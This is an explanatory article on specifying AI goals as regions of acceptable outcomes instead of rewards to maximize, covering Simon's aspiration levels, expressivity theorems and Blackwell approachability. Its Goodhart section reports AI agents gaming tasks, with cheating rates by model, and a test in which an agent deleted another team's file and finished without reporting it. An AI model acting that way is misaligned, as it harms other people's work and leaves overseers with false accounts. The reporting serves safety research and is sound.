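# Specifying AI objectives as regions of acceptable outcomes instead of rewards to maximize

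## What does it mean to give an AI a region to reach instead of a reward to maximize?

Programmers usually give an AI system a single number to maximize, such as points in a game or profit from trading. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, researchers call this number a reward. A smaller group of researchers proposes that the user instead measure several aspects of the outcome and specify which combinations are acceptable. The system then only has to reach one of these combinations. "Buy ten pieces of fruit and don't pay more than a euro each" and "keep the room between 19 and 22 degrees" are both goals of this kind. Supporters hope that a system with nothing to maximize will be less likely to take extreme actions. The basic idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in the 1950s, and the mathematics is mostly the geometry of convex sets.

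### From one number to several

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At every step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy is a rule that fixes, perhaps with probabilities, what the agent does in each situation. In the ordinary version every move also earns a scalar reward $r(s,a,s')$, a single number, and the agent adds these numbers up over an episode that runs from a starting state to a final one. Chance plays a part, so the same policy can earn different sums on different days. What counts is therefore the expected total, the probability-weighted average of the possible sums. The agent's job is to find the policy $\pi$ that makes it largest:

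$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_{t-1},a_t,s_t)\right]$$

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, keep all of this except the reward. In its place they put a function $f(s,a,s')$ that returns a list of $d$ numbers, one for each metric. A metric is one measured aspect of what happens, such as money spent, apples bought or harm caused. The sum over an episode is then a vector,

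$$\tau=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_{t-1},a_t,s_t)\in\mathbb{R}^d,$$

and the user supplies a target region $\mathcal{E}\subset\mathbb{R}^d$, which Dima and colleagues call an aspiration set. A policy fulfills the goal when its vector of expected totals lies in the region, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tau]\in\mathcal{E}$.

Specifying a region replaces the single reward with several metrics and, more importantly, drops the assumption that a higher number is better. A metric can be the temperature of a room or the stock of apples in a kitchen, which no one wants to increase without limit. The agent also never combines the metrics into a single score. If the user would accept a higher bill in exchange for more fruit, the shape of the region reflects that trade-off.

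The example in the paper is a shopping trip: ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mixture, for at most one euro per piece. With $o$ for oranges, $a$ for apples and $c$ for the cost in euros, the region is

$$\mathcal{E}=\{(o,a,c) : o\ge 0,\; a\ge 0,\; c\le o+a=10\}.$$

Three oranges and seven apples for 8.50 euros are in. Ten oranges for exactly 10 euros are in too, and no worse. Eleven apples for 6 euros are out, although a bargain hunter would call that the best trip of the lot. (The inequality limits the average price, so one apple at 1.50 does no damage if the others are cheap. Dima and colleagues also require the region to be bounded, so a careful user would add $c\ge 0$.)

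Since the fruit must add up to ten, the number of oranges fixes the number of apples, and the region can be drawn in two dimensions, with oranges on the horizontal axis and total cost on the vertical axis. The acceptable trips fill a square from 0 to 10 oranges and from 0 to 10 euros. A straight line between any two points in the square, such as two oranges at a total cost of 8 euros and eight oranges at 4 euros, stays inside it. A set with this property is called convex. Formally, a set is convex if, for every pair of its points $x$ and $y$, $\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y$ is also in the set for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the household insisted on ten of one kind, only the left and right edges of the square would remain. That region would not be convex, because a line from one edge to the other runs through mixed baskets that the household would refuse.

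Convexity matters here because agents can randomize. A mixed policy draws one of several policies at random and then follows it. An agent that tosses a fair coin between buying ten apples for 9 euros and ten oranges for 7 euros has expected totals of five apples, five oranges and 8 euros, the midpoint between the two trips. If the region is convex, a coin toss between two acceptable policies always gives a third acceptable policy. This fails for the household that refuses to mix, which would accept either trip but not the mixed basket that the expected totals describe. The feasible set, which is the set of all vectors of expected totals that some policy can produce, is convex because policies can be mixed. If the acceptable region is also convex, we can tell whether any policy fulfills the goal by checking whether two convex sets overlap.

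### Three goals that sound alike

The goal "ten pieces of fruit for at most ten euros" has only one meaning in a world without chance, but it has at least three when chance is involved, for example because the shop might be closed. It is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing.

Under the expected-total reading, which Dima and colleagues use, the averages must lie in the region, but the outcome on any single day need not. For example, suppose an agent tosses a coin every morning, buys nothing on heads, and buys ten oranges and ten apples for 18 euros on tails. Its expected totals are five oranges, five apples and 9 euros, which is well inside the region, yet it never does what the household asked for. This may be tolerable for fruit, since a household that shops regularly can live off its stock while the errors even out. But when a task happens only once, there are no later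 outcomes to offset a bad one.

The probability-threshold reading concerns the actual outcome, which must land in the region with at least a stated probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\tau\in\mathcal{E})\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the risk of failure that the user will put up with. The coin-tosser fails this test badly, with a success rate of zero. But some sensible agents pass it and fail on expected totals. Suppose an agent walks to a shop that is open 95 percent of the time, buys five oranges and five apples for 9 euros if it can, and otherwise goes home with nothing. It succeeds with probability 0.95. Its expected amount of fruit is 9.5 pieces, though, which is not ten, so under the expected-total reading it misses the region. (A user who cared could widen the region to "between nine and eleven pieces.")

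Under the maximum-probability reading the agent must make the chance of landing in the region as high as possible. This sounds like the most conscientious version of the goal, and it is reward maximization again. Pay the agent 1 at the end of the episode if $\tau$ lies in the region and 0 if it doesn't, with a running tally of the metrics in the state so that the agent can tell which. The expected total of this payment is the probability of success:

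$$\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathbf{1}\{\tau\in\mathcal{E}\}\right]=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(\tau\in\mathcal{E}).$$

Maximizing the probability of success brings back the worry about maximizing a reward. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success still has a reason to get to 99 percent and then to 99.9, by phoning every shop in town beforehand, placing backup orders and guarding the basket on the way home. If the agent only needs a 95 percent chance, it has no such reason once it reaches that threshold.

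These two goals differ only slightly in formal terms. If the reward of 0 or 1 is treated as another metric, the threshold becomes an ordinary region for expected totals, in which the new metric must lie between 0.95 and 1. Maximizing the probability means making that metric as high as possible instead. This has the practical advantage of always yielding an answer, whereas a region or threshold can be out of reach, and then the agent needs further instructions.

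### Herbert Simon's acceptable price

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) contains most of these ideas. In it, Simon criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who can rank every possible outcome and compute which action leads to the best one. He saw no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity, and suggested that they often use a much cruder payoff with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, someone selling a house might accept $15,000 or more and reject anything less. Simon called this boundary the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology.

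One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers on a house tend to come one after another, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller may never get to choose between the two. He also argued that when extra money adds little to the seller's well-being, scoring each offer as simply satisfactory or unsatisfactory approximates the true payoff reasonably well.

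Searching for an acceptable outcome takes less computation than searching for the best one. Simon tried this on two chess positions, looking only for a line of play that leads to a clearly won position. A sequence of sixteen moves allows roughly $10^{24}$ legal variations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them. He drew the same contrast in linear programming between checking that a plan satisfies a list of inequalities and finding the best plan. Anyone who will accept any payoff above a set amount can add that requirement as another inequality and stop at the first plan that satisfies them all.

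Simon also went from one payoff to several, complaining that classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples." Someone choosing between two jobs looks at salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and may have no common unit for them. A committee can have the same problem in comparing its members' interests. Simon proposed giving the payoff several components $V_1, V_2, \dots$ and calling an outcome satisfactory if $V_i\ge k_i$ for every $i$. With two components, the satisfactory region is everything above and to the right of the corner point $(k_1, k_2)$. This is a special kind of convex region, with minimums but no maximums, so more of each component is still welcome, or at least harmless. The fruit region, where eleven apples are as wrong as nine, does not fit this scheme because it also has maximums.

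Simon (1953), an earlier draft of the article written for the RAND Corporation under the same title, already distinguishes between the readings. It lists three rules for a payoff with a single component. The chooser may look for an action whose every possible outcome reaches the level $k$, one whose expected payoff reaches $k$, or one whose payoff has at most some small probability of falling below $k$. The second rule is the expected-total reading with one metric, and the third is the probability threshold. The published article kept only the strict first rule.

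In 1956 Simon gave the idea its lasting name when he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general "optimize." He expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. He liked this because it helps ensure that a satisfactory option exists and narrows the choice among several. But it fits poorly with the later use of the idea in AI, because an agent whose standards rise whenever the task proves easy drifts back toward seeking the best it can get. In the scheme of Dima and colleagues, the user sets the region for the task, and success does not tighten it.

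### Goodhart's law and the present case for regions

Simon wanted to reduce the computation a chooser has to do. The people who now argue for regions worry instead that a machine with all the computing power it needs will use it to maximize the wrong number. They call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, when the system scores well on the stated objective in a way the objective's author did not want. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it for AI agents as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent."

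How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, listed how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 percent, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8), so the order among the best models means little, but they are far too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

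In one of the test cases, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The test results show that capable agents exploit badly specified tasks, but not that a region would have helped. In this case a region could fail too, because "at least so many megabytes free" is already a region and the deletion falls inside it. The task lacked a metric for harm to other people's work. The fruit example has the same problem, since ten stolen apples at a cost of zero satisfy every inequality.

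The argument for regions therefore has to rest on something other than missing metrics, usually Goodhart's law. SatisfIA uses the common wording of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." SatisfIA is a research project on non-maximizing agents under Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, with about 15 volunteers. The four people who wrote the 2024 paper, including Dima and Heitzig, all belong to it. Taken literally, the law also counts against regions, because a range on a measure is a target too. The project's reply is that its metrics serve as "flexible aspirations" rather than fixed targets, which doesn't settle much. A better argument is that a measure may track its purpose well over the ordinary range but stop tracking it at the extremes. A maximizer pushes toward those extremes, where an agent with a target in the ordinary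 range has no need to go.

Heitzig's team has further reasons for using regions. Dima and colleagues write that many goals concern several aspects of the world at once, and it may not be obvious how to condense them into one reward. Human preferences are also hard to learn and hard to combine across the people affected. The team doubts that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe for a powerful system to maximize, given how long philosophers have argued about values without agreeing. Regions also have a use unrelated to safety, because a system that breaks a large job into subtasks can specify each one as a region, even if the overall goal is to maximize something.

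A region is also usually easier to reach than a maximum, so many policies will succeed, and the designer can favor cautious ones. The project emphasizes this freedom, and its planning algorithm allows such safety criteria to be used when it picks each action. The freedom doesn't make the AI safe by itself, but it lets the designer ask for caution without giving up the task.

SatisfIA's showcase example is a climate-managing AI whose task is to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without shrinking the world economy. The guarantee in the 2024 paper covers expected totals, although most people would take the task to be about the actual temperature. Equal chances of four degrees of cooling and six degrees of warming would meet the temperature target, because the expected warming is one degree. The paper's safety criteria are meant to steer the agent toward more conservative behavior,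 but they are heuristics, and the guarantee does not depend on them.

Heitzig's team also insists that its approach is not satisficing, despite the project's name. The team uses "satisficer" to mean an agent that still has an objective of which more is better, but stops trying to increase it at some level. If told to get at least ten apples, a satisficer could buy every apple in town and still meet its own standard, whereas an agent whose region contains exactly ten would fail by doing the same.

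## Can every acceptable region be rewritten as a reward?

An obvious objection to target regions is that they can be rewritten as rewards. For any region, we can measure how far the agent's expected totals lie from it. This distance is zero inside the region and positive outside, so minimizing it will bring the totals into the region whenever some policy can. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) poses the task in this form. An advantage is that when the region is out of reach, the agent still has an objective, which is to get as close as it can. But minimizing the distance is the same as maximizing its negative, so the agent is again maximizing a single number.

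Decision theory seems to support the objection. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. They proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet four consistency conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A policy is a lottery over courses of events, because it makes some likely and others unlikely. So a user with consistent preferences already has a number to maximize, expected utility, and the region is at best a rough approximation of it.

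In reinforcement learning, the general claim is called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, adds a bolder conjecture, that maximizing one reward in a rich enough world would produce perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities. For example, a squirrel that only minimizes its hunger still has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff about the location. A footnote separates the two claims, and only the reward hypothesis matters for regions. The paper supports it by arguing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

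### What weighted sums leave out

Scalarization turns several metrics into one number, most simply through a weighted sum. The designer picks a weight for each metric, and the agent's reward at every step is the weighted sum of the changes in the metrics. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists this among its examples and notes that it is ordinary reinforcement learning. If $v$ is the agent's vector of expected totals and $w$ is the vector of weights, the agent maximizes $w\cdot v$.

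No choice of weights can lead the agent to a point strictly inside the feasible set. Call the feasible set $F$ and suppose that a small ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $v$ lies in $F$ too. For any nonzero $w$, move a little way from $v$ in the direction of the weights:

$$v'=v+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w\cdot v'=w\cdot v+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\lVert w\rVert>w\cdot v.$$

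Since $v'$ is still in $F$, some policy produces it, and that policy scores higher than the one at $v$. Policies that maximize a weighted sum therefore always lie on the boundary of the feasible set.

Suppose a heater can hold a room at any temperature from 5 to 35 degrees, and the user wants 19 to 22. If the reward is the temperature multiplied by a weight, a positive weight leads the agent to choose 35 degrees, a negative weight leads it to choose 5, and a weight of zero gives it no reason to prefer any temperature.

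Some acceptable regions can be rewritten as rewards, because a reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the original metrics. For example, the reward for a heater could be one point for every hour in which the thermometer shows between 19 and 22 degrees. But there are other regions for which no reward works.

Suppose a truck carries four crates of medicine and has time to reach only one of two villages. The metrics are the crates that each village receives, so the two possible actions are worth $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The user wants each village to get at least 1.5 crates in expectation. If the agent drives to the first village with probability $p$, the expected totals are $(4p,\,4(1-p))$, and both reach 1.5 when $p$ lies between 0.375 and 0.625. Now let any reward pay $a$ for a trip to the first village and $b$ for a trip to the second. The expected reward is

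$$ap+b(1-p)=b+(a-b)\,p.$$

No reward makes only the acceptable mixtures optimal. If $a$ is larger, the agent always drives to the first village, and if $b$ is larger, it always drives to the second. If they are equal, every value of $p$ gives the same reward, including the two that leave one village with nothing. Weighting the two metrics equally produces such a tie, and weighting them unequally makes one pure action optimal.

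(The feasible set here is a line segment, which has no interior in the plane, and that is why equal weights produce a tie. If the truck may also stay at home, which is worth $(0,0)$, the segment becomes a triangle. A policy that drives to each village 40 percent of the time and otherwise stays put has expected totals of $(1.6, 1.6)$. It is acceptable, lies strictly inside the triangle and maximizes no nonzero weighted sum.)

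Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the general reason why some acceptable regions can't be rewritten as a reward. Every scalar reward has at least one best policy that involves no randomness, but a goal with constraints may have only randomized ones. In their example, an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk low enough to survive might have to choose at random, foraging half the time.

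### Why the distance is not a reward

The opening objection turned the region into a distance, and a distance is a single number. It does not, however, behave like a sum of rewards. When an agent mixes two policies, its expected reward is the matching average of their two rewards. For the truck, the distance does something else:

| Probability of driving to the first village | Expected crates | Distance of the expected totals from the region | Average distance of single trips from the region |
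|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 4) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | (1, 3) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (4, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each pure policy misses the region by 1.5, but choosing between them with a fair coin brings the distance to zero. A reward depends only on what happens during the trip, while this distance also depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, which nobody can tell from seeing a truck arrive with four crates.

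The last column of the table shows the result of turning the distance into a reward by penalizing the agent after each trip for how far that trip's deliveries were from the region. Every policy then does equally badly, because every trip leaves one village short. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts scoring each outcome and then averaging the scores with averaging the outcomes and then scoring the average. Scoring first can only give expected utilities. Averaging first allows curved functions such as the distance, but it ignores everything about the outcomes except their means.

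The answer depends on how the goal is read. Maximizing the probability of success can be written as a reward problem. The expected-total reading cannot, and neither can the demand for success with at least some stated probability. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove this last point in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of stating objectives. Suppose the user wants a particular course of events to have a probability of at least one half and doesn't care whether it is any more likely than that. Any function that scores this course of events above the others also rewards the agent for making it more likely, all the way to certainty, so no reward can express that a 50 percent chance, or even a 95 percent chance, is enough.

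Rewards still have a role in computing the distance. For a convex region $\mathcal{E}$, Miryoosefi and Jin use a duality result that we can write as

$$\min_\pi \operatorname{dist}(v_\pi,\mathcal{E})=\max_{\lVert w\rVert\le 1}\left[\min_{x\in\mathcal{E}} w\cdot x-\max_\pi w\cdot v_\pi\right],$$

where $v_\pi$ is the vector of expected totals under policy $\pi$. The bracket compares the lowest weighted score in the region with the highest score that the agent can earn. If the user of the truck asks for three crates per village, equal weights of $1/\sqrt2$ give a lowest score of $6/\sqrt2$ in the region, while the agent can get only $4/\sqrt2$. The difference is $\sqrt2$, which is the distance from the fair coin toss at $(2,2)$ to the corner of the region at $(3,3)$.

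But even these ideal weights don't give the agent a reason to toss a coin, since all mixtures score the same under equal weights. The algorithm of Miryoosefi and Jin therefore keeps changing the weights. It finds a policy that maximizes the current weighted reward, tries it, raises the weight of whatever fell short, and repeats. Finally, it draws one of the collected policies at random. Each collected policy maximizes some reward, at least approximately, but the mixture need not be the result of maximizing any one of those rewards.

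### The independence condition

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a region goal that no expected utility can represent must break at least one of four conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets them out for reinforcement learning. The preferences must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness). If $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ must be at least as good as $C$ (transitivity). If $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ must be exactly as good as $B$ (continuity). And if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, it must stay so when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery $C$ (independence). For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.

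The truck example violates independence. "Always the first village" and "always the second village" are equally unacceptable. If each is mixed half and half with "always the second village", the first becomes a fair coin toss, which is acceptable, and the second stays the same, so the two no longer rank equally. The other three conditions hold for a user who only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable. Bowling and colleagues show that the goal of maximizing one reward under a constraint on another can violate continuity as well as independence.

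Subramani and colleagues ask whether such goals are reasonable objectives that happen to violate the conditions or unreasonable ones, but they don't settle the question. In the truck example, the answer seems to depend on how often the task comes up. If the truck goes out every week, a user who cares about the villages' supplies can assign a utility to the deliveries actually made over the year. An agent that maximizes this utility can alternate between the villages without tossing a coin or violating the conditions. If there is only one trip, a coin toss gives both villages a fair chance. A user who values that cares about the probabilities themselves, which a utility that depends only on which village got the crates can't represent. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against stating goals as regions of expected totals for someone who cares only about what actually happens.

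The theorem is a weaker argument for rewards as engineers use them. It attaches a utility to a whole history, and a reward that reproduces that utility may need a memory of everything that has happened so far. Engineers usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences fit a Markov reward exactly when they meet the four conditions and a fifth. The fifth is roughly that putting the same step in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step alone. Even then, the discount on future rewards may have to vary from step to step.

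Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that don't involve incomparable values. Simon made the same complaint using apples and oranges. With a region, the user can call two outcomes acceptable without comparing them, whereas a utility function has to score one higher or both the same.

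### What tasks can a reward express?

Several groups have started with a task and looked for a reward that expresses it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined by a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward expresses such a task if the acceptable policies are all optimal and every other policy is worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. The main theorem shows that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward expresses the task.

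One of their examples resembles the logical operation "exclusive or". Suppose an agent always passes through the same two rooms and takes action 1 or action 2 in each. Its behavior is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two rooms. Actions 1 and 2 earn rewards $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the first room, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the second. The acceptable policies then earn $x_1+y_2$ and $x_2+y_1$, and the unacceptable ones earn $x_1+y_1$ and $x_2+y_2$. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

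This task is a region with a single metric, the number of times the agent takes action 1, which must equal exactly one. The possible totals run from zero to two, so the target lies strictly inside the feasible set. A reward can still specify the task if the agent remembers what it did in the first room, by giving 1 for doing something different in the second. Bowling and colleagues report that a later paper by Abel's group resolves the example with a richer state. Memory doesn't help with the truck, because it makes only one decision.

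Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, returns it. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each measurement. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The environments are too small for us to infer much about realistic tasks from the exact percentages, but the results show that these failures are not limited to a few hand-made examples.

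A reward with several components can specify more sets of policies than a single reward can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that, except in degenerate cases, every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional reward that separates it from the rest. In Miura's setup, a policy is acceptable if each component of its expected reward reaches a minimum, so the target is a convex region. For the two rooms, two components are enough, the count of action 1 with a minimum of 1 and the negative of that count with a minimum of −1.

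Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter requirement, that the reward must rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order as the original goal does. They require this because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the policies that training does find. They prove that a goal with several metrics meets this requirement only if it amounts to a weighted sum of those metrics. The result is related to John Harsanyi's theorem in economics, which shows that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

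Two of their examples are close to target regions. One goal ranks policies by how many minimums they satisfy, and the other maximizes one metric once a second has reached its minimum. Neither has a matching scalar reward, except in trivial cases such as a minimum that every policy meets. No reward matches the first goal because expected reward changes gradually as an agent shifts from one behavior to another, while the number of satisfied minimums jumps.

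Rewards do well on the weaker test of making a single acceptable policy optimal. Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. A designer can therefore write a reward for an acceptable policy of this kind, but only after solving the task to find one, and the reward leaves out the other acceptable policies.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to Silver and colleagues, that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs. Suppose the truck can also take a slow road through both villages and, after some breakage, deliver 1.8 crates to each. No positive weights make this the best choice, because one of the direct trips always scores higher. Choosing between the direct trips by coin toss would deliver more on average, two crates to each village, but one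 village would get nothing each time. The example counts against weighted sums, but a reward of 1 for delivering at least 1.5 crates to each village would make the slow road the best choice.

Silver and colleagues defended the single reward as the general case and other formulations as specialized variants of it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also object to Silver and colleagues' example of an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technologies and founding a corporation to get more. They compare it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. But they still propose maximizing a utility, which can combine the metrics in any way the user likes. Their argument therefore supports using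 several metrics more than it supports using a region.

More recent work has moved away from a yes-or-no answer. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a language for expressing preferences between policies, to be judged by both what it can express and how easy it is to compute with. Markov rewards are easy to compute with because they suit the standard planning and learning algorithms. Abel and Ho also mention a 2025 paper by Ávila Pires and colleagues, whose methods allow goals such as keeping a total within a range. The 2026 paper on concave utilities covers objectives that are concave functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. These include weighted sums, which are the simplest kind, and penalties for breaking safety constraints. Minus the distance to a convex region is also concave, so goals defined by convex regions belong to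 this family, in which most objectives are not rewards.

### From regions to maxima and back

Building an AI that accepts regions doesn't prevent anyone from using it as a maximizer, because a program that can reach any region on request can also find the highest achievable value by binary search. Suppose the user of the truck wants as many crates as possible for the first village, provided the second still expects at least 1.5. The user first requests a policy with at least 2 crates for the first village, and the program finds one. It fails when the user requests 3, but succeeds at 2.5, with $p=0.625$. Each request halves the remaining range, so ten requests narrow a range of four crates to about 0.004. Miryoosefi and Jin prove a general version of this search for programs that learn from experience and reach regions only approximately. The main overhead is a factor that grows with the logarithm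 of the desired precision.

A single region can have the same effect. If $M$ is the highest weighted score that any policy can reach, then the region

$$\{x : w\cdot x\ge M\}$$

contains the expected totals of the maximizing policies and of no others. "At least four crates for the first village" is such a region. So is "ten pieces of fruit for at most six euros" if six euros is the lowest price in town, because the agent then has to find the cheapest shop.

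How much freedom a region leaves depends on how far it extends into the feasible set. If the user of the truck asks for at least $t$ crates per village, $p$ can be anywhere from $t/4$ to $1-t/4$, a range of width $1-t/2$. At 1.5 crates the width is 0.25, at 1.9 it is 0.05, and at 2 only the fair coin toss is acceptable. A user who doesn't know what is feasible can't easily tell whether a demand leaves a lot of freedom or almost none.

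Even a region deep inside the feasible set doesn't guarantee moderate behavior. Dima and colleagues prove that the feasible set consists of all weighted averages of the totals that deterministic policies produce, and that each of its corners maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics. A standard theorem of geometry shows that any point in such a set with $d$ metrics is an average of at most $d+1$ corners. An agent can therefore reach any feasible region by choosing at random among at most $d+1$ policies, each of which maximizes some weighted sum. The truck does this when it tosses a coin to decide which of the two villages gets everything. A user who wants moderation on every trip has to ask for it separately, for example with a metric for how unequal each delivery is.

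## When can an agent guarantee the region in an unpredictable environment?

An agent that knows the probabilities in its Markov decision process can calculate its expected totals in advance, but markets, competitors and customers rarely follow fixed probabilities. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, David Blackwell (1956) asked which regions an agent can reach without knowing how its environment will behave. His theorem covers the worst case, in which an opponent may do anything, including try to keep the agent out of the region. The guarantee applies only to the agent's long-run average.

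### A game with several payoffs

Two players meet in the same game again and again. In each round the agent picks an action $i$ while the opponent picks an action $j$, and the result is a vector $r(i,j)$ with one number for each metric. Both may randomize. If the agent's probabilities are $x$ and the opponent's are $y$, the expected payoff is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}x(i)\,y(j)\,r(i,j).$$

The opponent stands for everything the agent doesn't control. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, calls this player Nature and notes that it can be one hostile rival or many independent people. The theory makes no assumption about Nature's motives, and the agent can't infer Nature's next move from its past ones.

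Let $\bar r_T$ be the agent's average payoff after $T$ rounds, and let $S$ be a closed convex target region. Blackwell called $S$ approachable if the agent has a strategy that drives the distance between $\bar r_T$ and $S$ to zero whatever the opponent does. The same bound on the rate of convergence must also hold against all opponents, so that none can delay it indefinitely.

With only one metric, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the answer. Suppose the agent wants an expected payoff of at least $c$, and can get it whenever it knows the opponent's probabilities before choosing its own. Then it also has a single mixed action that earns at least $c$ in expectation against every opponent, even one who knows the agent's probabilities before choosing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average, even if the opponent knows this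 plan.

### Why the order of play matters for vectors

*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a game with two metrics in which the order of play does matter. The agent and the opponent each pick a number between 0 and 1, $x$ and $y$ respectively, and the payoff is the pair $(x,y)$. The region is the diagonal, where $x=y$. For example, $x$ could be the output of a power plant and $y$ the demand of the town it supplies, both as fractions of the maximum.

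If the agent moves second, it sees $y$, copies it and lands on the diagonal. If it moves first, no choice of $x$ is safe, because the opponent can pick a different $y$. Randomizing doesn't help, since a random choice with average $x$ has the same expected payoff as $x$.

The minimax theorem is not enough here because the diagonal combines two requirements, $x \le y$ and $x \ge y$. The agent can guarantee either one separately, since an output of 0 never exceeds the demand and an output of 1 never falls short of it, but no single output guarantees both. The theorem gives a safe action for any one inequality, while a region with several metrics usually requires several inequalities to hold at once, each with a different safe action.

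Playing repeatedly solves the problem. Suppose the agent picks any $x_1$ in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move, so that $x_t=y_{t-1}$. Almost all the terms cancel when we subtract the two averages:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}y_t=\frac{x_1-y_T}{T}.$$

The two averages differ by at most $1/T$, so the average payoff is within $1/(\sqrt2\,T)$ of the diagonal, or about 0.007 after 100 rounds. The agent doesn't have to predict anything, because each round's error cancels most of the error before it.

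### Blackwell's theorem

Copying works for the diagonal, but other regions need a general method. Blackwell gave two tests for whether one exists, and Shimkin (2018) states both in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*. The tests are equivalent for closed convex regions, and such a region is approachable exactly when it passes them.

The half-space test looks at the region from outside. A half-space is everything on one side of a straight line in the plane, or of a flat surface in higher dimensions. For a direction $u$, let $h_S(u)=\sup_{s\in S}u\cdot s$ be the furthest that the region extends in that direction. The test requires that for every $u$ the agent has a mixed action $x$ with

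$$u\cdot r(x,j)\le h_S(u)\quad\text{for every action } j \text{ of the opponent.}$$

In other words, the agent can enforce any single half-space that contains the region, even if it can't enforce all of them together. The diagonal meets this condition because of the outputs 0 and 1.

A region $S$ passes the reply test if the agent, moving second, could answer every mixed action $y$ of the opponent with some $x$ such that $r(x,y)\in S$. The diagonal passes because the agent can copy the opponent's mixed action.

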